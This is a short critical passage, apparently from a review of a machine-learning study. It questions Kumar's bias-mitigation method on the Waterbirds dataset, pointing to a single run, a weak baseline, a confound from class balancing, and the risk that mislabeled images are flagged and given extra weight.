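The experiment covers one dataset and one training run, and its baseline is low. Fazla and Hashemi reached 81.2% on Waterbirds by weighting the two classes equally, without looking for bias-conflicting images. Kumar's procedure also balances the classes, so part of its gain probably comes from the balancing. A network has to memorize many mislabeled images one by one, so the blur test may flag those too, which would give them extra weight.
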